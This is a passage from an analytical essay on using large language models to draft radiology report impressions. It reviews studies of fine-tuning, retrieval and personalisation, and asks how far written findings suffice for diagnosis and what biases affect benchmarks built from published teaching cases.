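Calibration also requires the radiologist and the clinician to understand the words the same way. Farmer and colleagues cite a study of 15 common phrases for diagnostic certainty, in which radiologists and referring clinicians agreed on only one, "diagnostic of". Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center developed a lexicon that matches phrases to probabilities. According to Radiology Business' *RSNA 2017*, "consistent with" means more than 90%, "less likely" means 25% and "unlikely" means less than 10%. On that scale, pneumonia is "less likely" in the surgical patient, and 82% is too low for "consistent with". McCoubrie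 notes that few radiologists use standard lexicons and prefers Hartung and colleagues' approach of explaining the doubt in ordinary sentences, as if speaking to the clinician.

A radiologist can express doubt without hedging, in McCoubrie's sense of evasion to avoid commitment. For example, "possible pneumonia" is honest when the probability of pneumonia is 25%, but it is a hedge when the probability is 95%. Some radiologists may still see such doubt as hedging, which Mirvis calls "the national plant of the diagnostic radiologist", and the Australian and New Zealand guideline advises against the phrase "possibly represents".

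A radiologist can meet this objection with a differential diagnosis, which names the alternatives. It is most useful when the radiologist ranks them, since "atelectasis, pneumonia or aspiration" would fit many basal opacities. If the history is too limited to rank them, the radiologist can still explain how to proceed. Another Brigham and Women's Hospital sample describes a patient with sudden nausea and abdominal pain whose radiograph shows a 5 mm calcification in the right lower abdomen. The impression lists a phlebolith (a calcified clot in a vein), a stone in the ureter and an appendicolith (a calcified lump in the appendix). It then suggests a CT scan without contrast if the symptoms point to a kidney stone, or with contrast if they point to appendicitis.

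### Where interpretation begins

The diagnosis view is simplest if radiologists only describe in the findings section and only interpret in the impression. Hartung and colleagues recommend roughly that division, although they let radiologists label incidental findings as harmless in the findings section. Mirvis concedes that the two parts "always get mixed together".

In a passage on who may interpret images, the American College of Radiology says that interpretations may appear anywhere in a report. The passage is meant to stop nonphysicians from interpreting images under another heading, so the college defines an interpretation by its content and the thinking behind it, and includes drafts that only a radiologist can see. By that definition, a draft that turns "opacity" into "probable pneumonia" is an interpretation, although the passage is about staff, not software.

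The Royal College of Radiologists accepts that a radiograph report may not need a conclusion, so in a short report like the running example, the diagnosis could already be in the findings.

At least one company, RadPair, lets users of its AI drafting tool choose whether the impression summarizes the findings or adds a diagnosis. *Impression Preferences & Guidelines* describes this setting, called "Diagnostic Mode", which is off by default. The sample impression is "Right lower lobe consolidation" with the mode off, and the tool adds "likely pneumonia" when it is on. RadPair recommends leaving it off for radiologists who prefer to provide their own diagnoses.

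Even with the mode off, the tool does some of the synthesis. By default, it keeps chronic findings only if they relate to the clinical question, so for a patient with chest pain it would mention stable chronic lung disease and leave out kidney stones. If the radiologist dictated "right lower lobe pneumonia" in the findings, an impression that only repeats the findings will still contain a diagnosis.

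## The view that an impression is a message to particular readers

RadPair's setting lets each radiologist choose between a summary and a diagnosis. Radiologists who see the impression as a message would also want to choose its length, order, wording and advice, because two impressions can contain the same diagnosis and still suit different readers. In the running example, a general practitioner might need "Probable right basal pneumonia. Repeat radiograph in six weeks to make sure it has cleared." An intensive care doctor whose patient has a radiograph every morning does not need the second sentence.

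On this view, an impression is good if its author would sign it and its reader can use it, so good impressions can vary a lot. In *Reporting Practice Matters*, Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026) catalogued how chest radiograph reports differ even when radiologists agree about the patient. For example, some radiologists list every normal finding while others list only the abnormal ones, and some give a measurement where others write "mild". Jeong and colleagues had an LLM rewrite reports to follow different habits, and 13 radiologists then judged 480 pairs of original and rewritten reports. In 98.8% of the pairs, the radiologists thought the changes would make no difference to the patient's care.

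Radiologists care about these differences when they have to sign the result. In *Automatic Personalized Impression Generation for PET Reports Using Large Language Models* (Tie, Shin and colleagues, 2023), three physicians rated impressions of whole-body PET scans, which show where a radioactive tracer collects in the body. On a scale where 5 meant they would change nothing, they gave their own past impressions an average of 4.75 and their colleagues' 4.03. They marked their colleagues down mainly for organisation and unnecessary detail. A model that writes like a competent colleague would therefore still leave them with editing to do.

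Wording may also affect what happens to the patient. Between a quarter and two-thirds of radiologists' recommendations for more imaging go unfollowed, according to research cited in *Development and Assessment of an Information Technology Intervention* (2023), and clinicians are less likely to follow one that has no time frame. "Repeat radiograph in six weeks" is more useful than "follow-up recommended", even though the medical reasoning is the same.

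### Fine-tuning on local reports

Fine-tuning a model on a hospital's past reports is the most direct way to get impressions in that hospital's style. In each training pair, the input is a report without its impression and the target is the impression the radiologist signed.

These pairs don't distinguish medical knowledge from habit, so a model trained on them learns both. If the local radiologists number their conclusions and never mention old rib fractures, the model learns to do the same while it learns that an opacity can mean pneumonia. It also learns how often they hedge. Li, Renner and colleagues (2026), in *Corpus Characterization and Inverse Constitutional Fine-Tuning for Style-Aware Radiology Reports*, ran a labelling program on Stanford's public collection of chest radiograph reports. The program labelled pneumonia as present in 4,847 reports, absent in 3,322 and uncertain in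 19,367. A model trained on those reports would learn that a mention of pneumonia usually comes with a hedge, but the reports alone don't show whether that is good calibration or excessive caution.

Developers can also train a model to imitate individual radiologists. Tie and colleagues collected 37,370 PET reports from 65 physicians and added a marker to each input to identify the physician. In the notation used earlier, their model estimates

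$$P(y \mid x, x^b, r)$$

where $x$ is the findings, $x^b$ the background, $y$ the impression and $r$ the physician. After training, a user can keep the findings the same and change only $r$. In the paper's examples, this turned a long, detailed impression into a few short lines.

The three physicians rated the impressions the model wrote in their own style 4.08 on average, about the same as their colleagues' impressions (4.03), but the faults were different. The model's impressions fell furthest below the physicians' own on factual correctness (2.58 against 2.97 out of 3) and recommendations (2.69 against 3.00). A poorly organised impression from a colleague and a well-organised one with a factual error can get the same overall rating, although only the error is likely to harm the patient.

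### What happened at a second hospital

Tie and colleagues' best model, PEGASUS, and the other models from 2023 and 2024 are now several generations old, so the quality of their impressions is only of historical interest. Their results still help us understand what models learn from fine-tuning.

In *An open-source fine-tuned large language model for radiological impression generation*, Serapio, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned T5, an open-source model, on 282,525 CT, MRI and ultrasound reports from the University of California San Francisco Medical Center (UCSF). The input included the type of examination, the history and the comparison as well as the findings. They tested the model on 35,124 other reports from UCSF, then on 59,923 from Zuckerberg San Francisco General, a trauma centre that belongs to the same institution.

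| ROUGE-L | UCSF | San Francisco General |
|---|---|---|
| CT | 46.51 | 40.74 |
| MRI | 44.20 | 37.89 |
| Ultrasound | 50.96 | 24.61 |

The ultrasound score fell by more than half, from 50.96 to 24.61. The paper's abstract lists these figures for MRI, but the results table and main text both list them for ultrasound.

Gallstones look the same at both hospitals, so the model's medical knowledge should have carried over. The most likely reason for much of the fall is that the two hospitals write their ultrasound impressions differently. The trauma centre also sees many more emergency patients, and the model may have made more mistakes on them. ROUGE-L measures shared wording, so it cannot separate these explanations, and Serapio and colleagues had no one rate the ultrasound impressions.

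Their reader study covered only chest CT at UCSF, the model's home hospital. Five cardiothoracic radiologists each received 60 reports, 40 with a generated impression and 20 with the original. They rated the impressions and could edit them, but did not have the images.

| Average | Generated | Original |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy (out of 4) | 3.56 | 3.75 |
| Stylistic quality (out of 4) | 3.37 | 3.54 |
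| Words changed | 12.3 | 5.7 |
| Editing time (seconds) | 18.3 | 12.2 |

The differences in accuracy and words changed were statistically significant, but those in style and editing time were not. Even the impressions written by a specialist colleague needed almost six words of editing, which fits the view that radiologists want their own wording. But the model's impressions were rated less accurate than the colleague's, with the widest gap (3.40 against 3.86) in a mixed group that included scarring lung diseases and nodules. In the impression rated least accurate, the model named one pattern of lung scarring, usual interstitial pneumonia, where the readers preferred another, nonspecific interstitial pneumonia, and noted that the mistake could harm the patient's care. Serapio and colleagues described the choice between such patterns as subjective, so a radiologist's preference cannot always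 be separated from the diagnosis.

### Larger models from China

WiNGPT-7B, from 2024, was an attempt to cover all types of radiology examination with one model. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiology-specific LLM generates professional report impressions*, a team led by Lu Zhang in Shanghai trained it on 20 gigabytes of medical and general text, then fine-tuned it on 1.5 gigabytes of data that included 800 radiology reports. On the findings of 3,988 patients, its impressions had a median F1 score of 0.772 when compared with those of expert radiologists. An F1 score combines how much of the reference a text covers with how much of the text matches the reference, and 1 is perfect. An expert panel also compared the language of 1,014 generated impressions with the radiologists' versions and gave a median score of 5 out of 5. The study took place at one centre, so the results cannot show whether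 the model had learned radiology in general or that centre's way of writing about it.

In *Comparison of a Specialized Large Language Model with GPT-4o* (2025), Zheng, Zhao and colleagues trained LLM-RadSum on 956,219 CT and MRI reports from one hospital. Its median F1 score was 0.75 on new reports from that hospital and 0.44 on reports from four others. *Specialised AI Model Surpasses GPT-4o in Radiology Report Summarisation* identifies the training hospital as a cancer hospital, so both its patients and its house style may have been unusual.

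Li, Wang and Miao (2026) tried to deal with differences between hospitals directly in a newer model, MIRA. They fine-tuned it on reports from a collection of 1.87 million, which came from 42 hospitals in 22 Chinese provinces. The prompt specifies the hospital and the type of imaging, much as Tie and colleagues' marker specified the physician. This made the impressions more similar to the references. Twenty-four radiologists from six centres then compared MIRA's impressions with the originals without knowing which was which. The generated impression was at least as good in 69% of cases, and MIRA saved 0.46 minutes of drafting per report, according to OC Academy's *MIRA*. The other 31% were presumably worse than the originals. Saving half a minute per report adds up over a day's work, provided that the radiologist doesn't lose that time checking for errors.

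MIRA and LLM-RadSum both beat GPT-4o in separate comparisons, MIRA on 2,327 reports and LLM-RadSum on 1,800. In the LLM-RadSum study, three senior radiologists and two clinicians judged the impressions' content and their use in practice. Carey reported in *Should hospitals pursue local domain LLM adaptation for radiology reports?* that they found 88.9% of LLM-RadSum's impressions completely consistent with the original report, compared with 43.1% of GPT-4o's.

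This is good evidence that specialised training can improve more than style, but weaker evidence that a hospital should fine-tune its own model now, because GPT-4o is old and newer general models may need less help. Phadke and colleagues also compared a customised model with a general one, using 200 CT reports of cancer patients. In an editorial that Carey quotes, the radiologist Merel Huisman asked whether hospitals should adapt models themselves, use the latest general ones or wait for vendors to do the work. Huisman also cautioned that LLM-RadSum is a research output rather than a step towards a usable medical device.

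### Retrieving similar past reports

A hospital can also get local style from a general model without any further training, by putting suitable past reports in the prompt. Sorin and colleagues did this in their test of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 on CT scans of the lung arteries, which doctors mostly order to look for blood clots. They kept 11,399 of their 11,998 reports as a bank of examples and tested the models on the other 599. The method has four steps:

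1. An embedding model converts the findings of every report in the bank into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. The same model converts the new patient's findings, and a search program picks the $k$ reports in the bank whose findings are closest.
3. The program puts those $k$ findings sections into the prompt, each with the impression that a radiologist wrote for it, together with the new findings and the instructions.
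4. The LLM writes the new impression with these examples in view.

The examples affect the output a lot. For one patient with mild atelectasis and no clot, GPT-4o without examples wrote a five-item list that covered the heart, the lymph nodes and the aorta. With ten retrieved examples, it wrote "Negative for acute pulmonary embolism" and "Mild bibasilar atelectasis", matching the radiologist's impression word for word.

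Across all the settings that Sorin and colleagues tried, retrieved examples raised GPT-4o's ROUGE-L from 25.6–27.3 to 35.3–38.1 and Llama's from 17.2–27.6 to 29.4–42.5. Randomly chosen examples helped less. Both models scored highest with ten retrieved examples and the least random output. *Large Language Models in Summarizing Radiology Report Impressions for Lung Cancer* (2025) tested nine LLMs on Chinese reports and found that examples improved the best scores, but adding more was not always better.

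The bank and the test set could contain different reports on the same patient, which may have made the matches slightly too good. The larger limitation is that nobody rated the quality of the impressions overall, though a radiologist reviewed the 50 lowest-scoring ones from each model. For GPT-4o, 37 of the 50 had the wrong priorities or redundant details, and 5 had invented findings. For Llama, 34 were cut off or malformed, and 9 had invented findings. These error rates don't apply to the models' output in general because they come from the worst matches.

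In one of those poor matches, the radiologist wrote one line saying the chest was negative, with no clot. GPT-4o with retrieved examples wrote nine items, including a 12 × 7 mm thyroid nodule for which it recommended an ultrasound. Without the examples, it listed the nodule but recommended nothing. The recommendation may therefore have come from what other Mayo Clinic radiologists wrote about other patients' nodules. It could reflect useful local knowledge or lead to an unnecessary scan, and a low ROUGE-L score doesn't show which.

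The study's search also used only the findings, so it would retrieve the same ten reports for the feverish patient and the surgical patient in the running example. If eight of those ten impressions mentioned pneumonia, the LLM would probably write "pneumonia" for both patients. Adding the indication to the search should help, but the examples would still contain what radiologists wrote, which is not always what the patients had.

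### Drafting first and personalising afterwards

Fine-tuning and retrieval both produce the content and the style in one go. Separating them seems safer, since a developer could get the medicine right first and then adjust the wording. Sun, Leong and Li (2025), in *Coarse-to-Fine Personalized LLM Impressions for Streamlined Radiology Reports*, proposed a system along these lines:

1. **Draft.** They fine-tuned a small version of Llama 3.1 on 500 reports from the University of Chicago. It produces a preliminary impression with the main points.
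2. **Refinement.** Further prompts describe the role and the audience, and some include three examples of the desired style. The result can be a bullet list, a detailed version for experts or one in plain English. Sun and colleagues also describe further training on radiologists' feedback, to bring the output closer to what radiologists want.

Two radiologists compared 200 generated impressions with the originals. They rated 145 as equal, 14 as better and 30 as worse, and could not agree on the other 11. On ten test reports, the full system had a higher ROUGE score than the untuned Llama model (0.420 against 0.385) but a lower score for factual consistency (0.612 against 0.68). Sun and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their experiments showed better factual consistency.

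Ten reports are too few to establish a decline. The consistency score is also another model's estimate of whether the findings imply the impression, so it may penalise a reasonable diagnosis that goes beyond them. But one of the paper's examples shows how refinement can alter the content. The findings describe new consolidation and debris in the airways, "suggestive of aspiration". The expert version keeps the uncertainty and mentions a small, stable lung nodule. The basic version just lists "Aspiration", and the plain English version omits the nodule. Some readers may want fewer details, but a shorter impression should not make the diagnosis more certain.

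### Whether a closer match is a better diagnosis

These methods make impressions look more like local ones, but the scores are a poor measure of whether the diagnoses improve. Li, Renner and colleagues fine-tuned an image-to-report model on Stanford's reports and instructions about style, and its ROUGE-L score rose from 17.1 to 48.4. They attribute the gain to format and phrasing and explicitly do not present it as an improvement in clinical accuracy. Writing from images is a different task, but a findings-to-impression model would also score higher on ROUGE-L for imitating local format and phrasing.

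Imitating a radiologist's wording is harmless, but examples from Tie and colleagues suggest that imitation can also change the recommendation. One patient with lung cancer also had a nodule in the left adrenal gland. The model called the nodule indeterminate in the styles of two physicians, but in one style it recommended a dedicated CT or MRI scan, and in the other it wrote that the nodule "can be followed on future surveillance imaging". Tie and colleagues present the pair as similar diagnoses that differ in length, detail and phrasing. However, the patient would get an extra scan in only one case, because of a marker unrelated to the adrenal gland. The physician who read the scan considered the nodule stable and probably benign, and did not recommend anything.

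This is a single case, but radiologists do differ this much. *GPT-4o for Automated Determination of Follow-up Examinations Based on Radiology Reports* (2026) cites an analysis in which some radiologists were nearly seven times as likely as others to recommend follow-up, after adjustment for the patients and the examinations. It also notes that compliance with guidelines is often poor. Differences that large can't all come from adapting well to the reader. A model that imitates each radiologist would preserve them, including the habits of those who recommend too many scans or too few. A model for the whole hospital would probably move everyone towards the most common practice, which could reduce the variation but would not help where that practice is wrong.

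The methods also imitate radiologists more than they help the clinicians who read the reports. The training pairs and retrieved examples contain the impressions radiologists signed, but no record of whether the clinician understood them or acted differently because of them. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* (2026) describes a 2023 evaluation by Sun, Ong and colleagues, in which referring clinicians sometimes found GPT-4's impressions easier to understand than those by radiologists. GPT-4 had no local training, so a closer match to the radiologists' impressions might have made its own less useful to the clinicians.

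A developer could reduce the risk by checking that a change of style doesn't change the medical content. Jeong and colleagues built such a check into their rewriting method. After one LLM rewrites a report, another compares the rewrite with the original and rejects it if the diagnosis or the implied management has changed, and the process repeats up to five times. For the two adrenal impressions, the check should reject a rewrite that replaces the dedicated scan with routine surveillance. It would not correct a bad recommendation already in the draft, because it only looks for changes from the draft.

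## How much of the diagnosis can be reached from the written findings

What the model receives limits how good its draft can be. A hospital can give the model only the written findings if they are enough for a diagnosis, but otherwise the model also needs the indication, the prior studies or the images.

The written findings are not enough in the running example, since the same nine words fitted two patients with very different chances of pneumonia. The 2018 Stanford model needed the background text even to name the correct ankle. But a patchy opacity is among the least specific findings. A fat-containing mass in the kidney suggests angiomyolipoma, a benign tumour, almost regardless of the patient's symptoms. How much of the diagnosis can be reached from the findings therefore depends on how often they are as specific as the kidney mass.

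### Adding an expert's description of the images

*Medical Thinking with Multiple Images* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most striking evidence that text can be enough for a diagnosis. It introduces MedThinkVQA, a test built from Eurorad, the European Society of Radiology's online library of teaching cases. Each case contains a short clinical history, a set of images, a written summary of what they show, a discussion and the final diagnosis. In the standard version of the test, a model receives the history and the images and picks one of five diagnoses. There are 720 test cases, with about eight images each.

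Yao and colleagues wanted the questions to depend on the images, so they removed 1,254 cases that groups of text-only models had all answered correctly. For the wrong answer options, they favoured ones that another model had already chosen. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the models with 57.2%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 55.3% and GPT-5.2 with 54.9%. Guessing would score 20%. A radiologist and a surgeon scored 77.1% on a sample of 96 cases.

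They then gave four models the expert's written summary of the imaging as well. The accuracies below are approximate because they are calculated from the gains and ratios in the paper.

| Model | Without the summary | With the summary | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 35% | 76% | 41.5 |
| GPT-5-nano | 32% | 82% | 50.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 44% | 85% | 41.5 |
| GPT-5 | 46% | 88% | 42.0 |

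The summary also narrowed the gap between the models. GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap model, trailed GPT-5 by about 14 points without the summary and about 6 with it. Yao and colleagues conclude that the language inference is "largely adequate" once someone has described the visual evidence correctly. When the models worked from descriptions they had written themselves, accuracy fell by 3 to 12.5 points.

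The errors fit this explanation. Yao and colleagues split the models' explanations into steps and had GPT-5 label the faults, allowing several labels per step. Of 1,509 wrong steps, 63.6% involved a missed or misread image, 38.6% faulty reasoning, 24.0% a gap in medical knowledge and 12.7% a misunderstanding of the clinical scenario. Of the 182 wrong steps that were critical to the diagnosis, 69.2% involved image errors. Two medical experts also reviewed 202 steps by hand and found 44 with errors, 34 in reading the images and 10 in reasoning.

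A model that receives only text cannot misread an image, so most of these errors would not arise. Reasoning errors still could, and they are not rare. *UR$^{2}$-MLLM* (2026) describes an image-based model that correctly recognised overinflated lungs on a chest radiograph but diagnosed heart failure with fluid in the lungs. The paper places the error in the step from the findings to the differential diagnosis, where the model settled on a familiar disease. The model also made errors in reading the image, reporting an enlarged heart and an effusion that the radiologist did not confirm.

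### Diagnosing published cases from text

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the diagnostic performance of open source LLMs*, gave 16 models the history and imaging findings of 1,933 Eurorad cases, without the images, and asked for a differential diagnosis. GPT-4o had the right answer among its top three suggestions in 79.6% of cases, and Llama-3-70B in 73.2%. Another copy of Llama-3-70B marked the answers and agreed with radiologists on about 88% of those they checked.

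The newest text-only results found are from *Benchmarking and Adapting On-Device LLMs for Clinical Decision Support* (Munim, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on 207 Eurorad cases published in 2025, after the models' training data ended. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right diagnosis in 91.8% of cases and GPT-5.1 in 89.4%. Gemma 4 31B, which can run on a single consumer graphics card, reached 86.5%.

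The models in that study chose from the differential diagnosis published with each case. A radiologist dictating an impression has to produce the differential, which is a large part of the work. Munim and colleagues also report that 87.2% of all the models' errors were clinically plausible alternatives, but they counted any wrong answer on the list as plausible, which makes the figure less reassuring.

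"Diagnosis Please", a monthly quiz for experts in the journal *Radiology*, does not give a list of diagnoses to choose from. *Diagnostic performances of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, and Gemini 1.5 Pro* reports that GPT-4 solved 170 of 313 quiz cases (54%) from the history and written findings in an earlier study by Ueda and colleagues. *Diagnostic performances of Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (Kurokawa, Ohizumi and colleagues, 2024) tested those two models on 322 quiz cases with different combinations of input. The review *Trends and Trajectories in the Rise of Large Language Models in Radiology* notes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet performed better and that accuracy improved when the models had both history and imaging.

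Some of the rise from 54% to 79.6% and then 91.8% is probably progress, but the tests also differed. GPT-4 had to name the disease, GPT-4o had three attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a list.

### Findings by someone who already knows the answer

A more serious problem with all of these teaching cases is that the doctors who write them up usually already know the diagnosis, which can influence how they describe the images.

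Suppose the patient in the running example turns out to have inhaled food. The radiologist on duty that night may have dictated only "patchy opacity at the right lung base". A radiologist who writes up the case a month later might describe "opacity in the posterior right lower lobe, with material in the adjacent airway", because those details explain what happened. Both descriptions are accurate, but a model given the second has much less to infer. The second radiologist has already decided which details matter, and that decision is a large part of the synthesis.

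Often the case description states the diagnosis outright. Kim and colleagues had to discard 2,894 of 4,827 Eurorad reports, about 60%, for this reason. Munim and colleagues kept 207 of 350 cases after a similar screen. These screens remove reports that name the disease, but they leave in any details that the author chose because they fit the disease. Kim and colleagues warn that the choice of terms and emphasis may have made the models look better than they are.

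The gains of 41 to 50 points in MedThinkVQA may be more affected by this problem, because some of the imaging summaries may name the disease. Yao and colleagues checked the clinical histories for the diagnosis and discarded 137 cases as a result. They do not describe the same check for the imaging summaries, which come from the same library in which Kim and colleagues found many disclosures.

The human scores are another reason for suspicion. With the summary, GPT-5 reached about 88% and the much smaller GPT-5-nano reached 82%, while the radiologist and the surgeon, who had the history and all the images, got 77.1%. The comparison is rough, because the two clinicians answered only 96 cases and neither would be a specialist in every part of the body. But if a small model with a written summary does better than doctors with the images, the summary probably contains something the doctors could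 not easily get from them. I would treat the 41 to 50 points as an upper limit on what good findings contribute.

Teaching cases also differ from ordinary ones because authors submit them when the diagnosis is established and instructive, whereas many patients with an opacity get better without anyone finding its exact cause. Models may also have been trained on published cases. To test for this, Kim and colleagues added 60 brain MRI cases that had never been public. GPT-4o was almost as accurate on these (76.7%) as on the published ones, but Llama-2-70B's accuracy fell from 47.8% to 31.7%. With only 60 cases, the uncertainty for GPT-4o is about 15 points either way.

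### Reports from before the diagnosis was known

Routine reports avoid much of this bias if the radiologist dictated them before surgery and a pathologist established the diagnosis afterwards. For *Incremental Diagnostic Value of Clinical Information for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 301 such reports from two hospitals in China, on patients with liver, lung or breast lesions. They gave DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o the findings with basic details such as age and sex, then added the main complaint or history, and then relevant laboratory results. The table shows how often the models named the right disease, with the range across the three.

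| | Findings only | With complaint or history | With laboratory results too | Original radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver (101) | 64.4–68.3% | 69.3–72.3% | 72.3–76.2% | 81.2% |
| Lung (92) | 68.5–75.0% | 69.6–78.3% | 69.6–71.7% | 87.0% |
| Breast (108) | 64.8–67.6% | 64.8–65.7% | 63.9–65.7% | 60.2% |

These models got about two-thirds of diagnoses right from the findings alone, which is a respectable result on real reports. They are more than a year old, and current ones would presumably do better. The radiologists scored higher for the liver and the lung, but they had seen the images and probably the patients' records, so the gap does not show that they reason better from the same information. Their low score for the breast is mostly due to the scoring, because Zhang, Wang and colleagues marked a report as wrong if it gave a risk category without naming a disease. On the simpler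 question of benign or malignant, the radiologists were right in 91.7% of breast cases, compared with 75.0–80.6% for the models.

The averages don't show how badly GPT-4o did on benign lung lesions. Of the 92 lung patients, 66 had adenocarcinoma, the most common type of lung cancer, so a program that always answered "adenocarcinoma" would have scored 71.7%. GPT-4o scored between 69.6% and 73.9%. It did not name the right disease for any of the 24 patients with benign lesions, while the radiologists did for half of them. (The paper's discussion says that GPT-4o called all 24 malignant, but the results table shows that it recognised between one and three as benign, depending on the input.) All of these patients had surgery, so the benign lesions were probably unusually suspicious, but a program that calls nearly every lesion cancer is of little use to a surgeon deciding whether to operate.

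The quality of the findings also affects the result. *Comparative analysis of GPT-4-based ChatGPT's diagnostic performance with radiologists* used real preoperative MRI reports of 150 patients with brain tumours. GPT-4 named the right tumour in 73% of cases, compared with 65% to 79% for five radiologists working from the same findings. It was right in 80% of cases when neuroradiologists had written the reports, but in only 60% when general radiologists had. When GPT-4 could list several possibilities, the difference almost disappeared (95% against 93%). The general radiologists' findings seem to have contained enough to narrow the diagnosis down, but not always to settle it. The two groups may also have reported on different kinds of patients, which could explain part of the gap.

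*GPT-4 vs. radiologists* shows a similar drop for tumours in the mediastinum, the space between the lungs. GPT-4 was right for 73.3% of all reports and 60.8% of those that two thoracic radiologists had graded as low quality. Human readers' accuracy fell further on the low-quality reports, to 22.0% for residents and 51.1% for the most senior group. A model may therefore diagnose more accurately from a vague report than a doctor who has only the text. In practice, though, the radiologist who writes the impression can look at the images again.

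### When the findings are very short

Nakaura, Yoshida and colleagues (2023), in *Preliminary assessment of automated radiology report generation with generative pre-trained transformers*, gave the models far less information than a Eurorad summary contains. They chose 28 typical findings from a textbook, found a patient with a CT scan for each, and gave the models little more than a phrase. One input described a 31-year-old woman with a 22 mm "delayed phase-enhancing lesion" in the liver. GPT-3.5 listed liver cancer first, but the lesion was a haemangioma, a benign tangle of blood vessels.

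Two readers who did not know the source found no significant difference between GPT-4's drafts and the radiologists' reports in readability, description of the findings or overall quality, but they rated GPT-4 significantly lower for the impression and the differential diagnosis. GPT-4's first suggested diagnosis was right in 54% of cases, compared with 100% for the radiologists, but the right diagnosis was among its first five in 96%.

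The comparison was unfair to GPT-4, because the radiologists had the scans and the researchers had picked patients with a typical appearance. But the gap between 54% and 96% resembles the result for the brain tumours. As in the running example, a few words were enough to produce a good list of diagnoses but not to rank it. GPT-4 also made up some of the missing details. It described calcification in a kidney mass, although nobody had mentioned any.

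### Whether adding the image helps

If the written findings contain too little information, a developer could give the model the image as well. Ziegelmayer, Marka and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of GPT-4's Chest X-Ray Impression Generation*, tested this on 25 chest radiographs from a public collection. A blinded radiologist wrote new findings and a new impression for each. GPT-4 then wrote an impression from the findings, from the image, or from both, and four radiologists rated all the versions out of 20 without knowing which was which.

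| Source of the impression | Average score |
|---|---|
| Radiologist | 18.47 |
| GPT-4, findings only | 16.95 |
| GPT-4, findings and image | 15.54 |
| GPT-4, image only | 10.97 |

Adding the image made the impressions worse. The radiologist's impressions and those GPT-4 wrote from the findings alone did not differ significantly, though with 25 cases only a large difference would have reached statistical significance. The prompt, given in the preprint *Evaluation of GPT-4 for Chest X-Ray Impression Generation*, asked for "a short radiological impression" and did not include a clinical history. The study therefore compares text with images but does not show what the history would have added. The readers judged coherence, completeness, factual consistency and possible harm, but did not check the diagnosis against what each patient turned out to have.

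The result reflects how badly GPT-4 read radiographs in 2023 more than it reflects the value of images. An image can only help if the model reads it well enough to add something to the radiologist's description. Newer models improved on MedThinkVQA as they received more of the images, but they still performed far better with an expert's summary.

### What the history adds, and how often it is missing

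Zhang, Wang and colleagues found no statistically significant gain from adding the history or the laboratory results. They note that blood markers are especially useful for liver tumours, and for the liver all three models improved by seven or eight points between the first and last versions of the input. For the lung and the breast, the extra information made little difference or slightly lowered the scores.

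This does not contradict the calculation for the two patients with an opacity. The "history" for the liver and lung patients was only the main complaint, which may not reveal much about a tumour. Radiologists also distinguish tumours largely by their appearance, whereas an opacity from pneumonia and one from a collapsed lung can look the same. None of the 301 patients had a diagnostic question like the one about the opacity. Zhang, Wang and colleagues themselves cite studies of quiz cases and of brain MRI in which clinical information clearly improved the diagnosis. The value of the history probably depends a lot on the disease, so an average over tumours is a poor guide to its value for chest radiographs in an emergency department.

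Even where the history would help, the request form may not contain it, as the Johannesburg survey showed. AuntMinnie's *Can LLMs fill the communication gap with referring clinicians?* describes a study at the University of California San Francisco that tested whether LLMs could write better indications. Each model received the clinician's original indication and the patient's ten most recent clinical notes. Twenty radiologists gave the top rating for comprehensiveness to 6.6% of the clinicians' indications, 28.4% of those by a small open model, Qwen 2.5-7B, and 37.1% of those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

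These ratings suggest that the information missing from an indication is often somewhere in the patient's record. A hospital could therefore have one model assemble the history and another use it to write the impression. However, Claude's indications got the top rating for factual accuracy only 68.1% of the time (the clinicians' own got it 50% of the time), and a false history would mislead the second model. If the first model wrote "fever" for the surgical patient, for example, the second could reasonably conclude "probable pneumonia" from that false premise. The ratings do not show how many histories are too thin for a diagnosis, since an indication can miss the top rating and still be adequate, and the researchers did not test whether better indications lead to better diagnoses.

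In *ASCENT*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied how well models diagnose from incomplete information. They divided questions from the US medical licensing exam into steps, such as the patient's account, the physical examination, laboratory tests and imaging, and asked for the suspected disorders after each. (They call these "impressions", but they are not radiology impressions.) The F1 score of OpenAI's o3-mini rose from 0.66 at the first step to 0.76 at the third and later steps, and averaged 0.72. GPT-5.2, a newer model, averaged only 0.53.

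The low early scores matter here because a model that has only the findings is also working with partial information. If the physicians had written "respiratory disorder" and the model named a specific lung disease, the answer counted as too specific, an error much like writing "pneumonia" for an unexplained opacity. I doubt that GPT-5.2 is worse at diagnosis than o3-mini, because the score depends on matching the physicians' level of detail. Choi and colleagues also had no score for human doctors to compare with.

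In those runs, the models received the physicians' correct suspicions from the earlier steps. When o3-mini had to continue from its own answers, its score fell from 0.72 to 0.10, and it never recovered after a wrong answer. Choi and colleagues attribute this to errors carrying over from step to step, which can explain at most part of the drop, because the score was already 0.52 lower at the first step, where by their definition there was no earlier suspicion. The result is still a reason to be careful with a system that receives previous AI-written impressions as part of the patient's history.

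### What an unbiased test would need

A fair test would use consecutive patients, with findings that radiologists dictated before anyone knew the diagnosis. Researchers would delete any disease names from the findings and use pathology or follow-up to establish what each patient had. Some patients should have nonspecific findings, such as opacities, and some should have nothing wrong with them.

Each model would first write a diagnosis from the findings alone, then with the indication, then with the prior exams and finally with the images. It should express probabilities in its own words instead of choosing from a list, so that researchers could also check whether "probable" was justified. Radiologists would need to do the same from the same text. Otherwise, researchers couldn't tell whether a difference between them and the model came from reasoning or from what the radiologists were able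 to see.

Researchers could also directly measure how much a description hints at the diagnosis. Two radiologists, only one of whom knew the final diagnosis, would describe the same images, and a model would try to diagnose the case from each description. If the model did much better with the informed radiologist's description, the difference would show how much tests on published cases overstate its ability.

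The study by Zhang, Wang and colleagues comes closest to this, but it covered only patients who had surgery, did not add priors or images, and gave the radiologists more information than the models. Its radiologists may also have described lesions in ways that fitted the diagnosis they already suspected. That kind of hint is harder to remove because it is present in every routine report, but it matters less because a drafting system in a hospital would receive it too.

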